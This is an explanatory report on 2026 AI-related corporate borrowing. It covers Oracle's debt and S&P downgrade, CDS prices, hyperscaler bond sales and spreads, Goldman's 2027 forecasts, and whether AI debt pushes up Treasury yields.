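Published totals for Oracle's debt differ mainly because some include leases and some leave out loans. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the lowest total, which covers only the bonds in a Bloomberg index. The highest total below includes Oracle's borrowings and the long-term lease liabilities on its balance sheet.

| Total | Date | What it includes |
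|---|---|---|
| $117 billion | July 2026 | Oracle's bonds in Bloomberg's US corporate bond index |
| $125.3 billion | August 31, 2026 | All bonds, loans and other borrowings |
| $129.5 billion | May 31, 2026 | The same, before the summer's repayments |
| $131 billion | End of 2025 | Borrowings and, probably, leases |
| $155.9 billion | August 31, 2026 | Borrowings plus $30.6 billion of long-term operating leases |

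Richter's $131 billion figure predates the February bond sale. Oracle's November 2025 balance sheet can include at most about $120 billion of borrowings, so his total must include something else.

Oracle's $129.5 billion of debt was about 4.3 times its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), according to Euronext. A ratio above 4 is a sign of financial strain. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have ratios below 1. Oracle has signed large leases that it does not yet have to record as debt, and analysts who include them get a higher ratio.

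### Where Oracle's cash comes from

Oracle's free cash flow was -$23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. It improved to -$5.4 billion in the next three months, even though capital expenditure more than tripled from a year earlier, to $28.5 billion. It improved mainly because customers paid $11.4 billion in advance for computing. Without those prepayments, free cash flow would have been -$16.8 billion.

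Oracle's cash reserves grew from $31.3 billion to $36.4 billion over the summer, although the AFP report in The Straits Times describes them as shrinking every quarter. Without the combined $31.3 billion from the share sale and the prepayments, Oracle would have used up most of its cash.

Prepayments reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle has to deliver the computing later and will receive less cash when it does. It accounts for these payments partly as a loan from the customer.

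### Half of the future revenue from one customer

At the end of August, Oracle had $664 billion of signed contracts for services it had not yet delivered, about ten times its revenue in the last fiscal year. Oracle had reported $638 billion of these contracts in May, and S&P linked around half of that, more than $300 billion, to OpenAI, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). OpenAI has to raise much of that money itself.

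Oracle has made long-term commitments for buildings and equipment to serve OpenAI, and it would still have to pay for them if OpenAI paid late or bought less. It has limited this risk by having customers prepay for or supply some of the hardware. By June, this hardware came to $75 billion in its large AI contracts. If a customer that supplied its own chips fails, Oracle does not lose the cost of the chips, but it may still owe rent on an empty building.

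### The New Mexico data center

One of the largest of these buildings is Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico with a planned capacity of 2.45 gigawatts. A subsidiary of Blue Owl, Meta's partner in the Hyperion data center, is developing it, and Oracle will be the main tenant. The campus will generate its own electricity with natural gas fuel cells. Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the gas pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route.

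In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. The notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening date, but Oracle was not trying to leave the deal, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Oracle said the project was still on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments.

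The notice protects Oracle's cash, but if Oracle can postpone its payments in New Mexico, the developer and its lenders may have to wait for their money. At Hyperion, by contrast, Meta pays rent even if construction finishes late. A delay would also hurt Oracle, because it cannot collect revenue from computers that have no power. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said investors were worried about this, and that Oracle "feels it more acutely than its larger, more cash rich peers."

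### Why S&P cut the rating to BBB-

S&P warned in July 2025 that it might lower Oracle's BBB rating, and did so on July 9, 2026. According to PPC Land, S&P expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27 percent of Oracle's revenue to almost 60 percent in two years. Business software brings in steady payments from customers who rarely leave, while AI data centers need a lot of money upfront and earn it back over multiyear contracts.

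The cost had also risen much faster than S&P expected. After talking to Oracle, S&P raised its forecast of the company's capital expenditure for fiscal 2027 from $60 billion to $95 billion, and it now expects free cash flow of about -$42 billion for the year. The new forecast may still be too low, since spending at the first quarter's rate would total $114 billion over the year.

S&P has said Oracle's current finances are not those of an investment-grade company. It kept the rating at BBB- because it expects Oracle's AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. It could cut the rating again if Oracle's debt grows relative to EBITDA, or if free cash flow is not positive in 2028.

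Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P's investment-grade rating for Oracle is too generous. His paper, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026), points out that S&P forecasts a 412 percent rise in Oracle's debt between 2022 and 2028 but only a 271 percent rise in its interest costs. That would require a large fall in Oracle's average interest rate, which is unlikely for a company whose credit is getting worse. Leases may explain part of the gap, because S&P usually counts them as debt while US accounting rules treat the cost of many of them as rent. His other objection is harder to answer. The rating depends on positive free cash flow in 2028, and S&P says it has little visibility beyond 2027.

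Moody's rated Oracle one step higher, at Baa2, but with a negative outlook. It wrote in February that among companies building AI infrastructure, "none are as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle".

### What a junk rating would do

If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, some of its bondholders would have to sell. Funds that track an investment-grade index sell bonds that leave it, and some insurers and pension funds might reach their limits on junk bonds. Bloomberg's index uses the middle rating of the three big agencies, so a downgrade by S&P alone could not remove Oracle. If a second agency also cut Oracle to junk, $117 billion of its bonds would leave the index. If investors who had to sell owned a fifth of those bonds, junk bond funds and other buyers would need to buy about $23 billion of them, and would probably want a lower price.

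Forced selling would not change the interest on most of Oracle's existing bonds. The exception is a bond whose contract raises the coupon after a downgrade, often by 0.25 of a percentage point for each step below investment grade and for each agency. If the whole $25 billion sold in February had such a clause, and S&P and Moody's both rated Oracle one step into junk, the extra cost would be:

$25 billion × 0.50 percent = $125 million a year

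Leases could cost more than that. A developer borrows to build a data center, and its lenders rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent. If the lenders charge an extra percentage point of interest because the tenant has a junk rating, a $10 billion building costs $100 million more a year to finance, and the developer will try to recover that in the rent. This would mostly affect new leases, although some existing contracts may let a landlord ask for a deposit or other security.

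Higher yields will raise the interest on Oracle's existing debt only gradually, because the company pays about 4.5 percent on average and only $7.6 billion is due within a year. Replacing all of that at December's market yield of roughly 8.5 percent would add about $300 million a year, compared with operating income of $6.7 billion in the summer quarter alone. New borrowing is the bigger problem, since another $20 billion at that yield would cost $1.7 billion a year.

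In February, Richter thought a junk rating would raise Oracle's yields only slightly because investors were so eager for bonds. Investors have since become much less eager, and Oracle's yields have risen considerably even though it still has an investment-grade rating. A downgrade to junk might therefore add little to its yields, but only because much of the increase has already happened.

### The price of insuring Oracle's debt

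A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Dealers quote the fee in basis points of the amount insured.

The price of five-year protection against an Oracle default passed 200 basis points in July, the highest since records began in late 2008, according to 董. The previous record was set one trading day earlier, so the price had been below 198 throughout the first half of 2026. The later prices come from two Eastmoney articles, *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) and *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

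| Date in 2026 | Price in basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | 198 | $198,000 |
| July 20 | 203 | $203,000 |
| November 25 | 356 | $356,000 |
| December 4 | 385 | $385,000 |

The price implies a rough probability of default, assuming lenders would get back 40 cents on the dollar. The seller of protection on $100 of debt collects $3.85 a year and would have to pay $60 after a default, so it breaks even if the chance of default is about 6.4 percent a year. Over five years, the chance is about 28 percent, compared with 16 percent at the July price. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk and some buyers may be buying Oracle swaps to protect against a general slump in AI.

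The December record followed reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent that day and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. A month earlier, Meta had sold bonds also due in 2031 at 5.85 percent.

### Could Oracle's trouble spread?

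Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that if Oracle could not pay for something, that "could trigger contagion" across AI finance. The clearest route is through developers, which have borrowed to build for Oracle. Some of their lenders also finance other companies' data centers, and after losses on one project, a lender may charge more for the next or refuse to lend. Bond funds could also spread the problem if they sold Amazon or Meta bonds to reduce their holdings of technology debt.

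However, Oracle does not look close to default. At the end of August, its cash was almost five times the debt due within a year. If it could not raise more money, it would first have to slow its building program, which would hurt developers and chip suppliers well before it hurt bondholders.

Lenders have also continued to treat the other companies differently from Oracle. Investors placed record orders for Meta's euro bonds in November, the month the cost of default protection on Oracle's debt reached 356 basis points, and Amazon sold its convertible notes three days before Oracle's December record. Meta could still borrow as much as it wanted, but it had to pay a much wider spread than in April, so worry about AI debt was not confined to Oracle.

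The greater danger may be a shock that hits several companies at once. Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft is a large shareholder that also supplies it with computing. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft would all lose something. Investors might call this contagion from Oracle if its bonds fell first, even though the losses had a common cause.

### How Microsoft pays without selling bonds

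Brill's count contradicts Quirke's description of Microsoft as an active bond issuer. Investors trade Microsoft's older bonds among themselves, and Malek may have meant these when he told AFP that a buyer of Treasuries "might decide to buy Microsoft" instead.

Microsoft can pay for most of its capital expenditure from operating cash flow. By October, Fortune put the company's capital expenditure plan for 2026 at about $170 billion, $34 billion more than its operations had brought in the year before. Even if its cash flow had not grown, Microsoft could have covered the difference from its $95 billion of savings and had about $61 billion left, before dividends and share buybacks. It could also save money by cutting buybacks, which it increased in 2025 while Alphabet and Meta were reducing theirs.

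Microsoft also leases data centers from developers and rents computing capacity from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Those firms often borrow to build what Microsoft uses, and their debt does not appear in Microsoft's accounts.

Renting data center capacity is expensive because the supplier has to recover its borrowing costs from customers. According to AFP, the riskier data center specialists have paid more than 9 percent to borrow. If Microsoft could borrow at 5.5 percent, a supplier paying 9 percent would owe $350 million a year more in interest on $10 billion of equipment. By renting, though, Microsoft gets capacity sooner and can hand it back when the contract ends. A short contract also avoids financing short-lived chips with long-term bonds.

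A rental contract is still a fixed obligation, much like interest, because Microsoft has to pay whether or not its customers want the computing. PIMCO put the total for leases that the hyperscalers had signed but not yet recorded at $822 billion. Subtracting the amounts that Alphabet and Meta disclosed in the first half of the year leaves roughly $550 billion for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

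Microsoft therefore owes more than its small need for bonds suggests, though its risk is still lower than Oracle's. The two companies have similar kinds of obligations, but if demand for AI computing collapsed, Microsoft could pay its landlords from sales of Windows, Office and ordinary cloud services. Oracle's software business is also profitable, but it is much smaller than the commitments it would have to cover.

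| | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| S&P rating | BBB- | AAA |
| Bonds sold in 2026 | $25 billion | None by November 30 |
| Debt compared with EBITDA | About 4.3 times | Less than 1 times |
| Operating cash flow | $32.0 billion (year to May 2026) | $136 billion (2025) |
| Cash and short-term investments | $37.1 billion (August 2026) | $95 billion (end of 2025) |
| Capital expenditure | $55.7 billion (year to May 2026) | About $170 billion (plan for 2026) |
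| Leases signed but not yet recorded | Part of roughly $550 billion, with Microsoft and Amazon | Part of the same total |

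## July to November 2026: investors ask for higher returns

Oracle's bonds fell furthest, but from July onward investors wanted higher returns from all the hyperscalers, including those with the best credit ratings.

### July: a bigger discount on each new bond

The median new-issue concession on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was 2.25 basis points in 2025 and 12 in 2026, according to Murugaboopathy, who used LSEG data up to July. The spreads on their new bonds rose by a similar amount at every length:

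| Maturity | Median spread, 2025 | Median spread, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 basis points |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 |

A new bond's spread includes the concession. Since both figures rose by about 10 basis points, the older bonds were probably trading at about the same spreads before each sale as in 2025, though this is only a rough guide because medians do not add up exactly. Up to July, investors seem to have viewed the companies about as favorably as a year earlier, but they wanted a bigger discount to buy another large batch of bonds.

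Many buyers of these bonds soon had losses on paper. Of the 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 that had comparable prices, 78 had higher yields by July 28 than at issue, and the median increase was about 22 basis points. Rising Treasury yields explain some of the increase, but the investment firm Sage Advisory estimated that Amazon's July sale alone raised the spread on one of Amazon's older 30-year bonds by about 20 basis points.

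It also took fewer new bonds to move prices. Jeffrey Papai, who trades investment-grade bonds at Goldman Sachs, wrote in July that it used to take more than $75 billion of bond sales by AI companies to strain the market, and that $25 billion was now enough. 董 reports that in one week that month, the spread on Alphabet's 10-year bonds rose by 12 basis points and on Meta's by 16, while the average spread for all investment-grade bonds rose by 2.

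### September: AI bonds part from the rest

In September Jeffrey Gundlach, who runs the bond manager DoubleLine, put the spread on AI-related investment-grade bonds at about 125 basis points, up from 50, according to 董 in *新债王Gundlach警示：若美联储按兵不动，长端利率将大幅攀升*. He saw no real change for other investment-grade companies. Among junk bonds, AI spreads had risen from about 180 to 325 basis points, while spreads on other junk bonds were close to their lowest of the year.

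Figures from Papai support this. In October he removed nine companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Super Micro and Broadcom) from the investment-grade index. Without them the average spread was 2 to 2.5 basis points lower, according to 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026). The nine made up just over 6 percent of the index, so their own average spread must have been well above everyone else's:

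2 to 2.5 basis points ÷ 0.06 = about 33 to 42 basis points

A year earlier, removing these companies from the index had raised its average spread by about half a basis point. They then made up a little under 4 percent of the index, so their spread was about 12 basis points below that of the other companies. Investors had since gone from charging them less than the average borrower to charging them more, a change of roughly 50 basis points.

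Something about AI had to be causing the higher spreads, either the number of bonds for sale or doubts about whether the borrowers could repay them. If investors had feared a recession, they would have asked for higher spreads from every company. Gundlach blamed the number of bonds, which he expected to "continue to be an avalanche". Fund managers interviewed for Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) agreed. They did not expect AI companies to default, but they did not know how much more the companies would borrow, or when.

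The concession is good evidence for their explanation, because a company's new bond carries the same default risk as its existing bonds of the same length and rank. Default risk therefore cannot explain why the new bond has to yield more. Papai found that spreads on Goldman's basket of AI debt also followed the timing of sales, widening at the start of each wave of borrowing and narrowing in quiet months such as May and September.

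Doubts about the borrowers still played some part. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, told Reuters that he was selective about hyperscaler debt because more supply was coming and because he could not see what return the companies would earn on their investments. Uncertainty about those returns is a concern about credit quality, and it matters more for a 40-year bond or a weak company.

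### October: CoreWeave and the data center projects

The largest AI companies sold very few bonds in September and October. 鉅亨網 reports that by mid-October the market was on course for its first two consecutive months since the buildout began without an AI bond sale of more than $3 billion. That count must cover only dollar bonds, because Amazon raised the equivalent of $5.8 billion in pounds in September. Between August 15 and October 15, the average investment-grade spread rose by 1 basis point, even though the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates. It had risen by 27 and 15 basis points early in the two previous rounds of rate increases. Papai thought the shortage of new AI bonds was the main reason for the calm and expected it to end within two months.

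Riskier borrowers did worse in October. Bonds from CoreWeave, a junk-rated company that rents computing power to Meta and Microsoft, reportedly fell sharply because investors were worried about how much it owed, and the fall spread to other companies' debt. The price of default protection also rose steeply for Meta and Oracle. The hyperscalers were selling almost no bonds at the time, so new supply does not explain these moves well. Investors seem to have been worried about repayment, at least in CoreWeave's case.

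Investors also wanted higher yields on bonds that finance a single data center. Developers in the US were paying up to 7.2 percent on project bonds with investment-grade ratings, compared with about 6 percent for the average investment-grade bond. The bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus had yielded 6.58 percent a year earlier. On a $10 billion project, the difference between 6.58 and 7.2 percent is $62 million a year. Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, wrote in early November that recent prices showed how much buyers cared about the quality of the tenant.

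### $67 billion in a week

The lull ended on October 29, when Microsoft began its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years. The day before, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had told investors that the company would seek more funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so" (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Microsoft had less need to borrow than its rivals because it still expected positive free cash flow for the year to June 2027.

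Microsoft raised $25 billion from a bond sale, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026). Investors ordered more than four times that amount, Söderlund (2026) reported in *Storslam för Microsoft*. Brill's breakdown of the year's sales shows no bonds from Microsoft, so his figures must end before this sale, although he published the breakdown on November 30.

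Microsoft's AAA rating gave it little advantage when the sale opened. The banks first offered the 40-year bond at up to 135 basis points over Treasuries, about the same as comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). The final spread was probably lower because there were so many orders, but the initial one suggests that buyers wanted extra yield for taking on more hyperscaler debt, whichever company sold it.

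董 counts five hyperscaler bond sales, worth $67 billion, in about a week. Microsoft and Meta made three of them:

| Date | Borrower | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 29 | Microsoft | $25.0 billion |
| November 3 | Meta | $15.0 billion |
| November 4 | Meta, in euros | $10.1 billion |
| October 29 to early November | Two other sales | About $17 billion (the remainder) |

The sales raised the five companies' total for the year from about $229 billion to $296 billion, which is 36 percent of their expected capital expenditure for 2026. Goldman had forecast $250 billion for the whole year.

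Oracle may have made one of the two other sales. 董 reports that, five days after announcing the plan, Oracle used up in one morning a funding limit meant to last four years, but does not give the amount or say whether Oracle sold bonds. If Oracle did, the sale contradicted its February statement that it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026.

Lynam said the five companies were rushing to borrow because their combined free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter, and because some of them were raising money for 2027 early in case borrowing became harder. Meta mentioned in its filing the need to secure capital before competitors used up the available funding. It makes sense for each company to borrow early to avoid higher borrowing costs, but when several do so in the same week, they push those costs up.

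In the first days of November, AI borrowers paid an average concession of about 18 basis points, compared with less than 7 for other companies. The AI average since the start of 2025 was about 8. Spreads also rose for Meta, one of the borrowers investors had more doubts about. Its 30-year bond had a spread of 98 basis points in October 2025, according to IESE Insight, published by the Spanish business school IESE, and a new one had a spread of 220 in November 2026.

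### The fall in technology shares on November 5

On Thursday, November 5, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.4 percent, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and Nvidia fell more than 9 percent. *Bankruptcy or Robots* (Blumenthal, 2026), a letter to an investment adviser's clients, identifies that week's US election as the trigger. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, including seats in states with growing opposition to data centers, and investors expected tougher rules.

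Goldman's economists thought federal rules were unlikely to change much. They saw a greater risk of temporary local bans on construction, which could affect about 45 percent of the data center capacity planned in the US. A hyperscaler that could not build would need to borrow less, which might support the price of its existing bonds, but a developer that had already borrowed for a blocked site would owe interest with no rent coming in.

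Credit spreads had begun to rise before shares fell. On November 4, the average investment-grade spread was 4 basis points below its March high of 93, and the average junk spread was 11 below its high of 335. Lynam warned that the risk before early December was "clearly" toward wider spreads, and expected both averages to slightly exceed their March highs. She thought they would narrow again in late December, when companies usually sell few bonds.

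By her figures, the investment-grade average had risen by about 9 basis points since early September, when 董 reports it was about 80. If AI companies made up 6 percent of the index and no other companies' spreads had moved, theirs would have had to rise by another 150 basis points to produce that increase, so other companies must have been paying more too. Oil prices, tension in the Middle East and a sell-off in French government bonds had all unsettled the market in October, so AI borrowing was not the only possible cause.

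The hyperscalers seem to have sold few or no bonds in the three weeks after the fall in shares, since on November 28 EconoTimes still gave $296 billion as its highest figure for their sales. The wider AI industry kept borrowing, and Amazon ended the pause on December 1 with its $13 billion of convertible notes. These notes bring the five companies' total for the year to about $309 billion.

### Why fund managers cannot simply stay away

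Most large bond funds measure their results against an index, and some aim only to copy one. A bond index weights each borrower by its outstanding debt, so when a company borrows more, funds that copy the index have to buy more of its bonds.

The five hyperscalers made up 4 percent of the dollar investment-grade index in July, according to 董. Papai's nine companies were just over 6 percent in October. Their weight was higher, at nearly 8 percent, when he took account of duration, because the prices of long bonds move most when yields change. (A July estimate of 9 percent used a slightly different list of companies.)

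Suppose a manager owns no AI bonds at all, and the index has an average duration of seven years, which means that its value falls by about 7 percent if yields rise by one percentage point. If AI spreads then narrow by 50 basis points, the manager misses this gain:

7 × 0.08 × 0.50 percent = 0.28 percent

On a $10 billion fund, that is $28 million. It would be a poor result in 2026, when dollar investment-grade bonds had returned only 0.1 percent more than Treasuries by early November. If AI spreads widened by 50 basis points, the same manager would be 0.28 percent ahead. Owning none of the bonds is therefore a large bet, and most managers make a smaller bet by holding fewer of them than the index does. Goldman recommended holding less technology debt than the index in its forecast for 2027, according to 观点网's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026).

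Limits on lending to any one borrower have the opposite effect, and Reuters found that some managers were reconsidering their limits. In July, Goldman's strategists estimated that the hyperscalers could add about $510 billion of debt before they owed as much as the big US banks, which have long been the largest corporate borrowers. The hyperscalers have sold roughly $100 billion of bonds since then.

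### The case for buying

Other investors see the higher yields as an opportunity, because the companies are still very profitable. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, said the hyperscalers were in good shape and that the market was having short-term trouble absorbing their bonds. In an August research note, *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?*, Continuum Economics describes the hyperscalers' balance sheets as generally conservative, though it expects more concern about Oracle.

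Investors had plenty of money to lend, too. They put $12 billion into investment-grade funds in six weeks in the early fall, when the average yield passed 6 percent for only the third time since the 2008 financial crisis. According to 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药*, Goldman said in October that private investment funds still had $4.5 trillion to invest, so it was not worried about whether AI companies could find funding in 2027, but it expected more argument about the price.

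In late October, the credit rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta and Broadcom, citing commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. Goldman thinks most AI companies have high enough ratings to keep borrowing even after several downgrades.

Sun may well be right about the companies, but a bondholder can lose money even when a company pays everything it owes. If an AI bond with a duration of seven years yields 40 basis points more than an ordinary corporate bond, a rise of only 6 basis points in its spread lowers its price enough to cancel a year of that extra income. AI spreads rose by more than 50 basis points in the year to September. The bonds are a good purchase for an insurer that will hold them to maturity, if the companies stay sound. A fund that reports its results every quarter also needs companies to slow their sales of new bonds.

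### What Goldman expects in 2027

Goldman Sachs does not expect the bond sales to slow down. News reports have quoted two of the bank's forecasts for 2027, $740 billion and $1.2 trillion, but the figures measure different things.

The $740 billion debt figure combines $440 billion of bonds sold by the five hyperscalers with about $300 billion of project finance, which is borrowing for particular data centers or batches of chips. It excludes borrowing by smaller cloud companies, chip makers and utilities.

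The $1.2 trillion is the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which they will pay for mostly with their own cash. According to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026), Goldman expected nearly $1.2 trillion of spending and thought bonds would cover about 35 percent of it, or roughly $400 billion. That is the July version of the $440 billion. (Goldman also expects net sales of $1.15 trillion by all US investment-grade borrowers, which is easy to confuse with the spending figure.)

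| Forecast for 2027 | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $400 billion | July | Hyperscaler bonds |
| $420 billion | September | Hyperscaler bonds |
| $440 billion | Early November | Hyperscaler bonds |
| $740 billion | Early November | Hyperscaler bonds and project finance |
| $545 billion | November 17 | Project finance alone |
| Nearly $1.2 trillion | July | Hyperscaler capital expenditure |
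| $2.4 trillion | November 18 | All US investment-grade bonds, before repayments |

Within two weeks, Goldman raised its forecast for project finance from $300 billion to $545 billion, with $225 billion for buildings and $320 billion for chips, according to 东方财富网's *高盛上调2027年AI项目融资预期逾八成至5450亿美元 并提示融资成本走高* (2026). Including the $440 billion of hyperscaler bonds, this raised the total from $740 billion to $985 billion.

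The chip portion is the least certain, because some lenders will want guarantees from the chip maker, and Nvidia has said it will be strict about giving them. Goldman's asset management business, which makes its own forecasts, expects AI-related debt to exceed $600 billion in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026). Papai's personal estimate for bonds from hyperscalers and chip makers is only $340 billion, partly because he assumes that the hyperscalers will spend $930 billion rather than $1.2 trillion.

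Goldman's recent forecasts have mostly been too low. The bank did not expect Microsoft to borrow before the end of 2026, and in September Papai expected only one more large hyperscaler bond sale that year.

Investors will also need new money to buy nearly all of these bonds, because by Papai's count the hyperscalers and chip makers have only about $45 billion of older bonds to repay in 2027 and 2028 combined.

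## The US Treasury's complaint: does AI borrowing raise the government's costs?

Many of the funds that buy hyperscaler bonds also buy Treasuries. In August 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that AI companies were competing with other borrowers for investors' money, and suggested that the AI companies sell shorter-term bonds.

### Three days in August

On August 18, the yield on 30-year Treasuries reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2007. (The 5.31 percent that Patterson and Mallaby cite is probably a closing figure.) Investors were worried about the war with Iran and the government's finances, according to Reuters' *Treasury Secretary Bessent doubles US long-bond buybacks* (2026). The next day, the federal debt passed $40 trillion, and the Treasury announced that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds.

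In a buyback, the Treasury buys older bonds from investors before they are due. It then has to borrow the money again, probably for a shorter time, so total debt stays the same but less of it is long-term. The limit on each purchase of bonds with 10 to 30 years left had been $2 billion. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks* (2026), it would be at least $4 billion from September 9 to November 4, to make long bonds easier to trade.

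Bessent gave a fuller explanation in an interview on Thursday (CNBC, 2026). He said that few people trade long Treasuries in August and that company bond sales had influenced the market. He called much of that borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because AI companies expect such high returns that "they don't really care what they're paying." If he were a finance chief, he would sell more "belly debt", meaning medium-term bonds of around five years. He expects AI to raise productivity and bring down inflation and interest rates, which would leave a company that borrows for 30 years now still paying today's high rate.

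Bessent announced no rule to enforce this advice, and the hyperscalers' later sales suggest they did not follow it. Microsoft's October sale included a 40-year bond. In November Meta sold 30-year dollar bonds and, a day later, euro-denominated bonds due in 2065.

### Yields after the announcement

The 30-year yield fell to 5.18 percent on Wednesday, its largest one-day drop since October 2025. Half of the drop had reversed by Thursday (Taipei Times, 2026). By September 11 the yield was 5.35 percent, and Paul Donovan of the Swiss bank UBS wrote that the plan had had "no discernible impact" (Pringle, 2026, *If the Bloomberg Terminal bros are unhappy with what I'm doing*).

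Most of the later 30-year yields below come from Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* and *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (both 2026). The latest 10-year yield comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026), which uses Federal Reserve data. Some figures are closing yields and others are intraday yields, so a difference of a few basis points means little.

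| Date in 2026 | 30-year yield | 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 (low for the year) | 4.63% | |
| August 18 | 5.34% | 4.72% |
| August 19 (buybacks announced) | 5.18% | 4.66% |
| September 11 | 5.35% | 4.94% |
| October 5 (30-year peak) | 5.66% | Above 5.3% |
| November 6 | 5.26% | |
| November 13 | 5.48% | |
| November 23 | 5.30% | |
| Early December | | 5.06% |

The purchases were probably too small to make a lasting difference. Seven remained before the end of the quarter. The first could reach $6 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026). 财联社's *为削减长债标售铺路？* (2026) reports that the Treasury kept the limit at $6 billion in November. Seven purchases of that size would total $42 billion, which is $28 billion more than was planned before August 19. The increase would equal 0.5 percent of the $5.5 trillion of 20- and 30-year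 Treasuries outstanding.

The Treasury has sometimes bought much less than the limit. On November 17 it bought $1.18 billion of bonds, out of $4.5 billion that investors offered, according to EconoTimes. Bessent argued in September that a fall in offers was good news, because it showed that investors wanted to keep their long bonds.

The surprise may also have raised the government's borrowing costs, because investors who are less sure what it will do next may want a higher yield. The Treasury normally tells investors its plans well in advance, and Thomas Simons, chief US economist at Jefferies, said the announcement felt "shot from the hip".

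### How company bonds can raise Treasury yields

One borrower crowds out another when its demand for money raises the other's borrowing costs. Economists usually use the term for a government crowding out companies. Jurrien Timmer of the fund manager Fidelity calls the effect of AI bonds "reverse crowding out" (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*).

Suppose 30-year Treasuries yield 5.00 percent and a highly rated technology company offers 6.00 percent on a new 30-year bond. A pension fund sells some of its Treasuries to buy the company's bond. If many funds do the same, buyers will want a lower price for the Treasuries. A fall from $100 to about $99.23 raises the yield to 5.05 percent. The Treasury has to match that yield at its next auction, and on $25 billion of 30-year bonds the extra 0.05 percentage points cost taxpayers $12.5 million a year.

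Patterson considers this effect real but marginal. Many bond managers can choose between government and company debt, Patterson says, and will take the higher yield if a company's finances look at least as sound as the government's. Mallaby has seen figures suggesting that bond funds have already moved money from Treasuries into bonds like Meta's.

The Wall Street economist Ed Yardeni thinks the effect is large. US companies had sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds by the end of July, 27 percent more than a year earlier. He argued in August that so many new bonds would normally push up spreads, but spreads had barely moved, so "Treasury yields have had to rise to clear the market". He also noted that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries, net of sales, over the past year.

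Yardeni's argument depends on which spread he means. The average spread for all investment-grade companies did stay low, but the spread on AI bonds widened by at least 50 basis points in the year to September. AI companies therefore paid part of the cost of their own borrowing, which reduces the effect on Treasury yields.

### A small share of a very large market

The market for Treasuries is $32.2 trillion, about 144 times Wood's $223 billion. Even the $309 billion that the hyperscalers had raised by early December is only about 1 percent of that market.

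That comparison makes AI borrowing look smaller than it is, because nearly all of the $32.2 trillion already has owners. The effect on yields depends on how much new money investors must find. The federal deficit is close to $2 trillion a year, so the government borrows about $6.50 for every dollar of hyperscaler bonds.

Bloomberg's count of worldwide bond sales cannot show how AI borrowing compares with the US government's, because it must leave out Treasury auctions, and probably most other government auctions too. 董 reports from this count that cloud companies and data center developers supplied about a third of the growth in bond sales in 2026, twice as much as governments did. Amazon ranks fourth among the world's bond issuers in the same data, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. But the US Treasury offered $125 billion of securities in a single week in August, according to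 Smith (2026), in *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Deputy Assistant Secretary for Federal Finance Brian Smith*, and Amazon raised less than that all year.

The rows below give rough estimates of the effect in basis points. They assume that US GDP is about $30 trillion and that extra debt equal to 1 percent of GDP raises long-term yields by 2 to 3 basis points, a common range in estimates for US government debt. The last row uses a Bloomberg forecast, reported by 董, that cloud companies will invest almost $4.5 trillion over three years. It assumes that they borrow 35 percent of the money, the share Goldman expects for the hyperscalers in 2027.

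| AI borrowing | Amount | Share of GDP | Effect on yields |
|---|---|---|---|
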